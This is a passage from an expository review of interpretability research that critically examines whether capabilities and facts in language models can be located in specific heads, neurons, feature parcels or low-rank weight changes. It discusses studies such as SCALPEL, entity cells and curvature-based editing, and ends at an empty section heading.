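For the causal check, they restricted the residual stream to the directions of a chosen set of units and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer relative to the wrong one. The table gives the results for seven of the tasks.

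| Units kept | Comparing years | Agreement | Pronoun after an occupation | Pronoun after a name | Indirect object | Coloured objects | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 universal | 0.99 | 1.79 | 4.51 | 1.82 | 0.86 | 1.34 | 1.47 |
| 2 for comparison | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.13 |
| 2 for agreement | 0.00 | 0.53 | 2.20 | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 6 for indirect object | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.46 | −0.16 | 0.67 | −0.53 | −0.12 |
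| 22 random | −0.30 | −0.38 | −1.63 | −0.61 | −0.56 | 0.12 | −0.78 |

The agreement row is the best evidence for shared operations. Two units that the method assigned to subject–verb agreement help the model even more when it chooses between "he" and "she". The tasks have different scales, but the difference remains after dividing each figure by the effect of the universal units on the same task, which gives 0.30 for agreement, 0.49 for pronouns after an occupation and 0.52 for pronouns after a name. Zhang and colleagues also found no units dedicated to pronouns, and conclude that the model chooses pronouns by combining components that have other uses. These two units may carry a property of the subject, such as its number or gender, to the position where the model predicts the next word, which would be a narrower operation than grammar but a broader one than agreement.

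The results in the other rows are less clear. The table marks four effects of the comparison heads outside their own family as significant, although Zhang and colleagues write that these heads have no notable effect there. The loss on the indirect-object task is larger than the gain on comparing years. The indirect-object units, which include two name-mover heads, lower the score on coloured objects, even though Merullo and colleagues found that the two tasks share most of their heads. Both results could be right if the shared heads carry names along one direction and colours along another.

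The label "universal" also depends on a threshold. Lowering it by 20% changes the class of 36 of the 168 units. In one version of the method, the threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores, so about 17 units would pass in any network, even one without shared parts. The causal check therefore matters more than the classification. The universal units pass it in GPT-2 Small, where they help with all twelve tasks. In Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, they clearly help with only the two pronoun tasks, and 22 randomly chosen units help more with those tasks.

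### Parcels and their links to capabilities

An attention head may be too coarse a unit if it carries several signals. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds smaller units first and then examines which capabilities use them. It starts from *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that researchers train to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. For Gemma2-2B, one of Google's small open models, the list has 16,384 features in each of 26 layers.

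They ran the model on questions and answers from many datasets and recorded which features were active in each sentence of the answers. After dropping features that were rarely or almost always active, they grouped features that responded to the same sentences, with a small penalty for groups that spread across distant layers. This gave 270 *parcels*, a term they borrow from maps of the brain. A language model named each parcel from the examples that activated it most, with labels such as "Country Identification".

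The number 270 had the best overall score of the parcel counts tried, which ranged from 10 to 300, so it shouldn't be read as a count of the model's natural parts. Only 40% of that score measures how well the features cluster. The rest measures how good and how distinct the parcels' descriptions are, largely as judged by a language model.

The list of capabilities comes from the names researchers use. Sun and colleagues collected terms from 5,683 papers, merged those with similar meanings and kept 45, including "causal reasoning" and "verification", along with the datasets that the papers used to test them. They then scored the link between capability $c$ and parcel $p$ as

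$$M(c,p)=\tfrac12\, z\big(R_c(p)\big)+\tfrac12\, z\big(Q_c(p)\big),$$

where $z$ puts the two terms on a common scale. $R_c(p)$ combines how active the parcel is on the capability's datasets with how much steering it changes the probability of the right answers, in equal parts. $Q_c(p)$ is the similarity in meaning between the parcel's description and the capability's definition. Half of the link is therefore a comparison between two pieces of text.

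To check the links, they suppressed parcels and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. It fell significantly more when they suppressed parcels strongly linked to a capability than when they suppressed unrelated ones. Suppressing a given parcel also harmed the capabilities linked to it more than others. This second comparison tests whether a parcel's effect is specific to those capabilities.

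The check is partly circular, though, because a parcel could be given a strong link for having a large effect under the same kind of intervention. If the two rounds of interventions used the same examples, some of the difference was guaranteed. A cleaner test would score the links from activity and descriptions alone, and use interventions only for the check.

The suppression was also harsher than an ablation. For every feature in a parcel, it subtracted the feature's direction multiplied by its highest observed activation, even at positions where the feature was inactive. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, but subtracting its highest activation pushes the residual stream into states the model may never reach on its own. The results support a causal connection between parcels and groups of datasets, but they are weaker evidence that the 45 named capabilities are the right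 way to group those datasets.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the "Country Identification" parcel was more active when Gemma2-2B answered falsely. On NQ-Open, which asks plain factual questions, it was more active when the model answered correctly, and the difference was almost the same size. If the parcel does the same thing on both datasets, whether it helps the model answer correctly depends on what else the model does with its output.

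In a separate experiment on learning, Sun and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. The models did better on two-step questions when their training mixed single-step and two-step questions than when it used the same number of examples, all of them two-step. Practice on a simple operation therefore helped with a task that combines it with another. This supports the idea of shared operations, at least when researchers design the data so that the combined task depends on the simple one.

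### A capability as a change to the weights

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, reject the search for components altogether. They argue that one component can serve many capabilities and that one capability can involve many components. They represent a capability by the small change to the weights that removes it. Their method leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains an addition to it,

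$$W = W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA ,$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns. This is LoRA, a common technique for cheap fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues use $r = 2$, so the addition can affect a layer only through two directions of its input.

The training data for each capability consists of questions $x$ with a correct answer $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$. For single-token answers, the objective is to minimise

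$$\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)+\lambda_1 T+\lambda_2 N+\lambda_3 S .$$

The first two terms give the gap between the right and wrong answers, which should shrink. $T$ penalises any effect of the addition on ordinary text, $N$ penalises large weights, and $S$ pushes as many weights as possible towards zero.

They applied this to 24 capabilities, using questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and people filtered. The questions are very easy, such as what bees make, with "honey" and "milk" as the options. The table shows results for some of the capabilities in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The general score is the model's average accuracy on fresh questions from all 24 capabilities. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The intact model has a general score of 0.497 and a perplexity of 11.1.

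| Capability removed | Accuracy on it | General score after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 0.516 | 11.1 |
| Translation | 82.5% → 57.5% | 0.513 | 11.1 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 0.480 | 11.2 |
| Common sense | 94.9% → 56.4% | 0.379 | 12.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% → 24.1% | 0.426 | 17.2 |
| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 0.415 | 50.6 |
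| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% → 75.0% | 0.519 | 11.0 |
| Average of all 24 | 67.5% → 41.6% | 0.472 | 13.9 |

Removing a capability lowers accuracy by an average of 26 points on the target and 2.5 points in general. Maths looks the most separable, while removing common sense or reading comprehension harms performance much more broadly.

However, a large fall in one capability would barely change the general score. Each capability contributes only about 1/24 of it, so a 50-point fall on a closely related capability would lower it by about 2 points. The full table of 24 removals by 24 tests would show whether such falls occurred, but the published results give only the average. The maths result is also strange. The general score includes maths questions, so it should fall a little when maths is removed, but it rises. Other scores may have improved, or the model may still be able to do sums when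 it writes its answers freely.

A score of 0% is suspicious. In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues count a question as correct if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would score about 50%. To score 0%, it has to give the wrong answer the higher probability every time, so it can still tell them apart. (Some intact models score far below 50%, so the larger table may use another measure.) The objective allows this outcome because the gap between the right and wrong answers can keep falling below zero, and in some of the indirect-object examples the model does end up giving the wrong name the higher probability.

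The model may have taken another shortcut on the moral questions. The right answer to most of the printed examples, such as "Is it right to help others?", is "yes". If that is true of about four in five test questions, a model that switched to answering "no" every time would score about 20%, close to the 19.4% in the table.

Fu and colleagues also compared SCALPEL with eight other methods on five tasks, letting each method change only ten components. SCALPEL lowered accuracy on the indirect-object task by 43 points and left the general score at 0.49. Causal tracing lowered accuracy by 38 points, but the general score fell to 0.04. The comparison is uneven, because SCALPEL trains its changes while the others only choose where to add noise. The result also counts against the claim that components are the wrong place to look for capabilities, since SCALPEL did well by changing only ten.

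The size of the trained change in each layer shows roughly where in the model a capability lies. Fu and colleagues also measured these changes for the 67 grammar tasks in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The changes are largest in the earliest layers for tasks about the forms of words, including agreement, and in later layers for tasks about sentence structure. Tasks about meaning don't share a layer where the changes are largest. Among the 24 capabilities, the changes peak in early to middle layers for basic language tasks, in middle to late layers for reasoning, and latest for creative tasks.

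This shows where an edit is efficient, which isn't necessarily where the model does the relevant computation. In GPT-2 Small, the specialised heads, including those for agreement, are mostly in the late layers. Blurring the difference between "key" and "keys" in an early layer would ruin agreement even if the model chose the verb in a much later one.

### Compact in one description, spread out in another

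Both a set of neurons and a low-rank change can describe the same ability, and whether it looks compact depends on which one a researcher uses. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and that its activity for arithmetic lies along $a$ and its activity for French along $b$:

$$a=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\qquad b=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1).$$

Setting the first neuron to zero removes a quarter of the squared length of both $a$, the arithmetic direction, and $b$, the French direction. Each ability is spread across the whole layer, so the two can't be separated by neuron. But each corresponds to a single direction, and because $a \cdot b = 0$, removing everything along $a$ destroys the arithmetic signal and leaves the French one intact.

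Superposition makes removing a feature less clean, because four neurons have room for only four directions at right angles. Suppose the layer also stores a fifth feature along $c = (1,0,0,0)$. Since $a \cdot c = \tfrac12$, removing $a$ now takes away a quarter of the squared length of $c$. The loss is much smaller in larger layers. With 2,048 dimensions, removing one random direction takes away on average 1/2,048 of another's squared length, or about 0.05%. A researcher can therefore remove one feature with little damage to the rest, even when the features overlap.

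Sets of neurons can also have separable functions when single neurons don't. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, reports an example in Qwen3.8-27B. He asked the model to name both the pattern in a text, such as a tipping point, and its subject, such as ecology. Silencing about 4% of the neurons stopped the model from naming the pattern but not the subject, and silencing a different, overlapping set did the opposite. This would be a double dissociation, but Nordfors shows it on only 14 texts and doesn't disclose how he mapped the neurons. The silencing also seems to have done more general damage, since the model called an ordinary passage about ecosystems nonsense when the tipping-point neurons were silenced.

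### Whether the claim can fail

The claim that arithmetic is compact in *some* description is almost impossible to refute, because if capability neurons fail a test, a defender of separability can try heads, then directions, then low-rank changes. For example, subtracting the average activity on one set of prompts from the average activity on another always gives a single direction, however arbitrary the sets are.

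Low rank doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues found that rank-1 changes were enough to lower accuracy by 20 points on translation and by 44 on moral reasoning. The sum of two rank-1 changes has rank 2 at most, so unless the two interfere, a rank-2 change could remove both translation and moral reasoning, although nobody would call the pair one capability. A rank-2 change to all the matrices that SCALPEL can change in Llama-3.2-1B also has about 1.4 million adjustable numbers, which SCALPEL fits to at most 320 training questions. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the two directions need not be unique or minimal.

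The claim can be shown to be false if the researcher fixes the description first, finds the part using one task, and then tests it on others. Huang and colleagues' capability neurons did badly on this kind of test. Researchers may revise the description afterwards, as long as they run a new test on the revised version. A finding about attention heads remains true of heads even if researchers find nothing equivalent in neurons.

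The shared-parts view can also be hard to refute. Whenever someone finds a part that serves only arithmetic tasks, defenders of the view can say that the part performs an operation those tasks share, such as fetching the numbers. To make the view testable, they need to name the operations in advance and predict which tasks will fail together. For instance, if an attention head finds earlier matches, removing it should harm performance on tasks with repeated names, colours or random tokens, but not on tasks in which nothing repeats.

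Even if researchers could remove a model's arithmetic without affecting anything else, the result wouldn't show which view is right. A model that builds arithmetic from shared operations still needs something to recognise a sum and activate them, and that part could be specific to arithmetic. Removing it would stop the model from doing sums, even though the part doesn't do the addition itself. To distinguish the two views, researchers would have to supply the missing signal from outside, as Merullo and colleagues did for colours but without revealing the answer, and test whether the rest of the network can still add.

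## Can what a model knows be separated from what it can do?

If knowledge and capabilities occupy separate parts of a network, removing everything a model knows about France should leave it able to add as well as before, and removing its arithmetic should leave it able to place Paris in France. Huang and colleagues made the stronger claim that capabilities have locations and single facts have none. But researchers had been trying to locate facts for years, and a 2026 study seems to have found single neurons that one model needs in order to recall anything about a particular person or place.

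### Facts as entries in a memory

Each feed-forward neuron has a set of weights that determines which inputs activate it, and it adds a vector to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues (2021) compared the weights to a key in a memory and the vector to the value the memory returns when an input matches that key. The keys they could interpret matched fairly shallow patterns in the text.

Dai and colleagues proposed that some of these entries, which they called knowledge neurons, also hold facts. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. For each fact, they used several prompts and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left two to five neurons per fact, typically in the top layers. Setting these neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and had little effect on other words.

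Meng and colleagues also placed facts in feed-forward layers, but at a different depth. Their causal tracing results suggested that a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network retrieves the fact and that attention near the top copies it into the answer. They then changed facts by rewriting feed-forward weights with a method called ROME.

### What these methods find

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search used to find knowledge neurons also works for grammar, which suggests that the neurons it finds are not specific to knowledge. The study applied the search in BERT to 1,000 sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". One neuron scored highly for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities of words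 that express number, but such edits had only a limited effect on which word the model preferred.

This shows that the search doesn't specifically detect facts. It adjusts its threshold until two to five neurons remain, so it will usually find a few neurons for whatever a set of prompts has in common. Niu and colleagues also suggest that the mechanisms for grammar and facts may not be distinct. Using one method on both doesn't show this, because the neurons for "those" could be different from the neurons for Ottawa. If anything, two neurons are a rather compact location for grammatical number, which a model needs in a great many sentences.

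Their criticism of ROME is stronger. A model that has learned a new fact, and not just a new response to certain words, should be able to use the fact elsewhere. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also give a different city when asked where he studied. Yao and colleagues (2023) found that edits carried over to questions like this about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for simple rewordings. Niu and colleagues added two tests, and ROME failed both. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also name Canada when asked which country's capital is Rome. After learning something about toothaches, the model should apply the new fact to tooth pain.

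They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. I think this defines knowledge too strictly, because someone who can translate a French word into English but not back still knows something. A model could likewise store "Canada, capital, Ottawa" separately from the reverse. The failures show that the edits are narrow, which makes it harder to correct a model's beliefs, but a narrowly stored fact could still be stored in a particular place.

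A successful edit is also poor evidence of where a model stored a fact, because Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, which is used to locate facts, barely predicts which layer is best to edit.

A more direct objection is that the neurons change with the wording. Chen and colleagues took several wordings of each fact and located neurons for each wording. Their consistency score for a fact is the number of neurons that appear for more than one wording, divided by the number that appear for at least one. If three wordings give the sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g, h}, only one of the eight neurons recurs, so the score is 0.125.

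In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the consistency threshold under all three localisation methods tested. The percentage depends on the threshold, but the remaining facts weren't very consistent either, with average scores between 0.16 and 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the inconsistent ones. So by these methods, hardly any fact in that model has a fixed set of neurons.

They also erased the neurons. For the inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording hardly affected the other wordings. The score for generalisation to other wordings was 0.04, compared with 0.30 for the consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score for the inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and lowered the score for unrelated questions from 0.90 to 0.50. Erasing a random set of the same size might do similar damage,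 so this last result needs a control before we can conclude much about facts from it.

Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are specific to individual queries, and that attention selects the right ones for each. This structure would be even finer than the item-level hypothesis predicts, since the item here is a fact in one particular wording.

### One neuron for Barack Obama

All of these methods look for the whole fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) looks only for the fact's subject. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. The paper's version is the *entity cell*, a neuron that responds to one person, place or other named thing, whatever is asked about it.

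To find it, they use prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", which keep the name and change everything else. They record each neuron's activation at the last token of the name, and express it as $z$, the number of standard deviations from that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. The neuron's score is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

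A neuron with a mean activation of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 200. With a standard deviation of 20, it would score 20. The highest-scoring neuron is the candidate cell. Yona and colleagues list 100 attributes for the prompts, but elsewhere describe using only two prompts per entity. With two prompts and around half a million neurons, some neurons will have nearly the same activation twice by chance, and their small standard deviations will raise them in the ranking.

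In a search of Qwen2.5-7B for neurons associated with each of 200 popular entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers for 99% of the entities. These layers are much earlier than those where Dai and colleagues and Meng and colleagues located facts, which would make sense if the model first identifies the entity in the question and retrieves the answer later.

The first causal test multiplies the cell's activation by a factor that falls from 1 to −3. For the Obama cell, the recall score for facts about Obama dropped from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed an automated version of this test. At −3, though, the cell adds its usual vector reversed and tripled, which could push the model away from Obama even if it normally has other ways to recognise him. Setting the activation to zero would better test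 whether the model needs the cell.

The second test is whether activating one cell is sufficient for the model to answer. Yona and colleagues replace the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activity at X to the average for all entities, and then activate one cell. They count a success if the first token of a right answer is among the model's five most likely next tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, activating the named entity's cell succeeded 63.3% of the time. Activating another entity's cell and using the average alone each succeeded 1.8% of the time.

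The gap is impressive, but the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, from nine values up to 200 times the normal difference from the average. They acknowledge that this could make the result look better than it is. The result also covers only cells that had already passed the suppression test. Of the original 200 entities, 74 (37%) passed both tests with a single neuron.

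Other model families do worse. The table shows how many entities passed each test when the researchers could activate up to five neurons.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the Obama cell also ranked first for most misspellings of his name. One cell ranked first for both "FBI" and its full form, and another did so for Paris written in several scripts. In the other four models, the top cell stayed the same in only 30% to 50% of such checks.

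In the published list of cells, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method takes its measurements at the end of the name, so some cells may respond partly to that word. This can't be true of every cell, because Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. The Troy cell passed the suppression test for the city but not for Helen. The Madrid cell passed for both the city and the club, so "entity-specific" is too strong a description of the Madrid cell.

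This contradicts the broadest version of the claim that individual knowledge can't be localised, at least in Qwen2.5-7B, because a single neuron can determine whether the model recalls facts about one person and not another. But each of these cells corresponds to an entity, not to a single fact. Suppressing the Obama cell should stop the model from recalling his wife, birthplace and party together, and no entity cell holds "Obama's wife is Michelle" by itself. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to facts that may be spread across the network. The results of Chen and colleagues could then also be right, with the neuron for the subject staying the same while the neurons for the answer change. A stable subject neuron would also help explain why Huang and colleagues' paraphrases shared far more neurons than expected by chance, though well short of full agreement.

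### Fast answers and slow answers

If facts are hard to separate from one another, they might still be separable as a group from reasoning. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate them by behaviour. They gave 15 models multiple-choice questions in two ways. In the fast condition, the model had to answer with one letter and nothing else. In the slow condition, it wrote out its reasoning first. They take accuracy on fast answers as a measure of knowledge, and the gain from slow answers as a measure of reasoning:

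$$\text{reasoning gain} = A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{fast}} .$$

The net gain from letting a model write out its reasoning is the number of wrong answers this corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. With Llama 70B on MMLU, reasoning corrected 7.2% of all answers and made 5.9% wrong, for a net gain of 1.3 points. Averaged over the models, reasoning raised scores by 19 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered them by 1.4 points in history and 3 in political science.

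Fast accuracy is a flawed measure of knowledge because it counts every correct fast answer as retrieved knowledge, even if the model guessed it or worked it out before its first token. The researchers' example asks how many ways there are to assign 20 courses to 10 professors, two each. The model's fast answer, 20!/2¹⁰, is right, but it may have been a guess. Guessing also inflates the scores. Llama 1B gets 35.1% of fast answers right, but it would get 25% by choosing at random among four options.

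Yang and colleagues also conclude that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning mainly in the higher ones. They compared each layer's activations in the fast and slow conditions using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar two sets of activations are. In the two models they examined, activations in the lower layers were similar across the two conditions, while those in the higher layers differed.

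But higher layers also prepare the next token. In the fast condition the model is about to write a single letter, and in the slow condition a paragraph, so the higher layers would probably diverge even if neither answer needed any reasoning. A good control would compare two kinds of fast answer, such as a single letter and the full text of the option. If the higher layers diverged as much there, the result would be about output and not reasoning. This part of the study also did not switch off any layers, so at best it is evidence of representational localisation.

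In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress that earlier findings about layers don't imply a strict separation between knowledge and reasoning. They define the difference as one of degree. In knowledge retrieval, a model recalls or reads information and transforms it little or not at all, while reasoning needs intermediate steps such as calculating or comparing. Most tasks need some of each, so they place 24 benchmarks on a continuum.

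In one of their controls, they measured how many of the values in each layer's output were close to zero. The benchmarks seemed to differ in the lowest layers, but adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt shrank the differences, and the new ordering of the benchmarks correlated only weakly with the old one, at 0.37. Knowledge benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks didn't differ significantly with or without the added word. If one added word can change the results this much, the much larger differences between a fast prompt and a slow one could easily affect a comparison of layers across prompts.

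They did find a difference with linear classifiers trained to predict the right option from a model's activity just before it answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifiers' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 69 points above the baseline of always naming the most common option. On MathQA, a set of maths problems, it was only 11 points above. Using the same prompt template for both kinds of benchmark didn't remove the difference.

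The gains on the other two benchmarks were closer, at 22 points on BioMixQA, which tests biomedical knowledge, and 18 on LogiQA, which tests logic. A classifier also can't recover an answer that the model hasn't worked out yet, or never would, so a low score may mean that the problem needs written steps or is too hard, and not that reasoning happens in a different part of the network. Wang and colleagues didn't intervene on any component, so they describe their findings as associations.

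### Removing the weights that few texts use

A causal test needs a way to choose weights without deciding in advance which tasks count as knowledge. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) chose them using the curvature of the loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it has high curvature in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes it rise sharply.

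Curvature tends to be high for a single memorised passage, because even a small change to the weights it depends on spoils the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions in weight space. Suppose each of 1,000 texts has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that text and zero for the others. Each of these directions has an average curvature of 0.1 across all the texts, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1. Shared directions therefore have higher average curvature than memorised ones, even though the order is reversed for any single passage.

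Computing the curvature for every combination of weights would be impossible in a large model, so they used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text similar to its training data.
2. For a weight matrix $W$, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back, and found the main directions of each, $v_j$ for the activations and $u_i$ for the gradients.
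3. They estimated the curvature of each pair of directions as $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how strongly the gradients and activations vary along them.
4. They kept the pairs with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

If $S$ is the set of pairs they kept, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \left(u_i^\top W v_j\right) u_i v_j^\top .$$

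They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B. The procedure needs no list of memorised passages, although they used one to decide which layers to edit. The table shows what share of its original score the model kept on each kind of test.

| Kind of test | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
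| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The best evidence here that knowledge can be separated from ability comes from comparing the two kinds of factual question. One of the datasets, TriviaQA, appears both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. The model has to understand the question and produce an answer in both versions, but it needs to remember the fact only when the page is not supplied. The edit mostly harmed the model's recall of facts.

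Arithmetic is a capability, but it declined even more than factual recall. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model's working matched the original's exactly until the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that it may calculate using directions that few other tasks need. The narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found would fit the second explanation, since a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is useless for most text. Merullo and colleagues don't rule out that the model also has a more delicate general procedure, like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed.

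The location of the edit could also matter. Nikankin and colleagues found that the neurons that produce answers to sums are in the second half of the network, which in this model includes layers 23 to 25. Merullo and colleagues chose those layers because editing them suppressed recitation, but the same edit in early layers might spare arithmetic. The results are also hard to reconcile with a simple division in which lower layers hold knowledge and higher layers handle reasoning. Removing weights this late should then have harmed logic more than facts. It harmed facts more, though facts could still start from an early layer and need later ones to reach the answer.

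The results at the top of the table call for some caution. The edit did some general harm, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Guessing also contributes more to scores on logic than to scores on sums. On a true-or-false task, a model that scored 60% and then lost the ability entirely would still score 50% by guessing, so it would appear to have kept 83% of its performance.

The printed example of improved logic doesn't inspire much confidence either, because it shows that a right answer on this kind of test can come from bad reasoning. Asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", both models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model then reaches the right answer only because it combines this result with "False" using "and", where the original used "or".

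Finally, arithmetic may just be fragile. A one-digit error makes an answer wrong, while a slightly damaged explanation can still lead to the right option. Removing random weight components until perplexity rose by the same amount could test this. If arithmetic also fell by a third, curvature would explain little of the loss. There is some evidence that curvature matters, because tasks with stronger activations along the low-curvature directions, relative to the high-curvature ones, generally declined more.

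### Forgetting fifteen facts

One could also train a model to forget facts, rather than removing weights, and test whether it can still reason. Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) tried this in *Digital Metabolism*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 15 facts about which country a city is in. They aim to produce a "pure neural logic core" that reasons well and looks facts up elsewhere.

The training objective had four terms. The first changed the model's weights to make a classifier fail at identifying the city's fact from the activity in layer 20. The second penalised the right answer when the prompt contained no information about the city, and the third rewarded it when the prompt did. The fourth kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

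| Model | Correct with the fact in the prompt | Correct from memory | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Not given | 100% | 93.3% |
| Trained only to use the prompt | 100% | 95% | 88.5% |
| Trained to forget | 100% | 0% | 6.7% |

The second row is a good control because it shows that learning to read the answer from a prompt doesn't by itself make a model forget. The classifier's 6.7% is chance level, or one in fifteen. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the facts may remain in other layers, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

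More importantly, the training may have removed more than these 15 facts. In one of the paper's plots, the model's activity for cities after training is mixed up with its activity for fruits. The paper says the model still keeps the information that a city is a city, but the plot suggests otherwise, at least in layer 20. If the model confuses cities with fruits, it has lost much more than 15 facts. Testing it on cities that weren't in the training data would show how far the damage extends.

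The theoretical argument for preserving logic is that if the gradient for recalling facts is nearly at right angles to the gradient for reasoning, a small step along one hardly changes performance on the other. Peng and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients as 0.11, where 0 would be a right angle. However, in a model with about half a billion weights, two random directions would have a cosine of around 0.00005, so 0.11 is about two thousand times larger than chance. The argument also covers only small steps, but they trained for 50 passes through the data.

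More importantly, the second gradient was for answering from a supplied text, not for reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure the cosine with GSM8K. They report that the model began to write out its steps on GSM8K after forgetting the facts, and suggest that it was compensating for lost recall. But they warn that this could be a side effect of the term that keeps its predictions close to the original model's. So the experiment shows that a small model can stop recalling 15 facts and still read them from a prompt. It doesn't show whether the model can still reason as well as before, because writing more steps isn't evidence that the steps are right.

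### Recall is an ability, and some sums are facts

A model needs some ability to use any of its knowledge, though these experiments treat knowledge and ability as opposites. The fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada is an item of knowledge. Recalling capitals is a capability by the definition used so far, because a model does it with many such items. A model that fails to name Ottawa may therefore have lost either the fact or the ability to recall it.

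Losing a fact affects one item, while losing the means of recall should affect Ottawa, Paris and Tokyo together. Entity cells fall in between, because suppressing the one for Obama removes access to every fact about him but not to facts about other people. In the curvature experiment, the model's accuracy on the largest cities of countries and the lead singers of bands changed by only a few points, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value. A general failure of recall would probably have hurt all three. The edit seems more likely to have removed particular facts, especially ones that the training text rarely mentions, although rare facts might also be the first to suffer if recall became slightly worse overall.

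Arithmetic is also hard to classify as knowledge or ability, because the skill can depend on memorised facts. Children memorise that 7 × 8 is 56 and then use it to multiply 47 by 38. A model could do the same, with a store of memorised results and a procedure for combining them. Removing the store would ruin its arithmetic even if the procedure were intact, and its answers would look much like those in the sheep problem, with a sound plan and a wrong total. Giving the edited model a table of the basic results in the prompt would help show whether it had lost the facts or the procedure. If its accuracy recovered, it had lost something closer to facts than to a method.

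The difference between knowledge and ability is therefore probably one of degree, and may depend on how many different texts use the same weights. A recited passage uses weights that help with almost nothing else. The name of a company's chief executive comes up more often and in many wordings, and the largest city of a country comes up more often still. On this view, a very common fact can be more robust than a rare skill. The curvature results fit this view, since recall of the most common facts barely changed while maths scores fell by about a third.

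The rarity explanation can also be tested. The method of Merullo and colleagues keeps whatever is widely used in the text from which it estimates curvature. If they repeated the estimate on text with far more sums, the weights for addition should rank higher, and the same edit should spare them. If arithmetic performance still fell as much, rarity wouldn't be the explanation, and the precision that sums require would be a more likely cause.

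## Can a capability be moved into or confined to part of a network?

Most of the experiments so far removed something from a network and recorded what failed. Removal can show that a part is necessary for a capability, but not that it is sufficient. Adding the part to another model tests that. For example, if the two maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B only fetch the numbers, copying those heads into a model that can't add wouldn't enable it to add.

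A transferred part is never sufficient by itself, though, because the recipient model supplies the rest of the network. So a successful transfer may have *installed* a capability that the recipient lacked, or *elicited* one that it already had, as a better prompt might. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model that translates well after seeing ten examples can translate, even if it fails without them. To show that a transfer installed something, researchers have to beat the score that the unmodified recipient gets with the best available prompt, and many experiments use a much weaker baseline.

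### Neurons that track the answer

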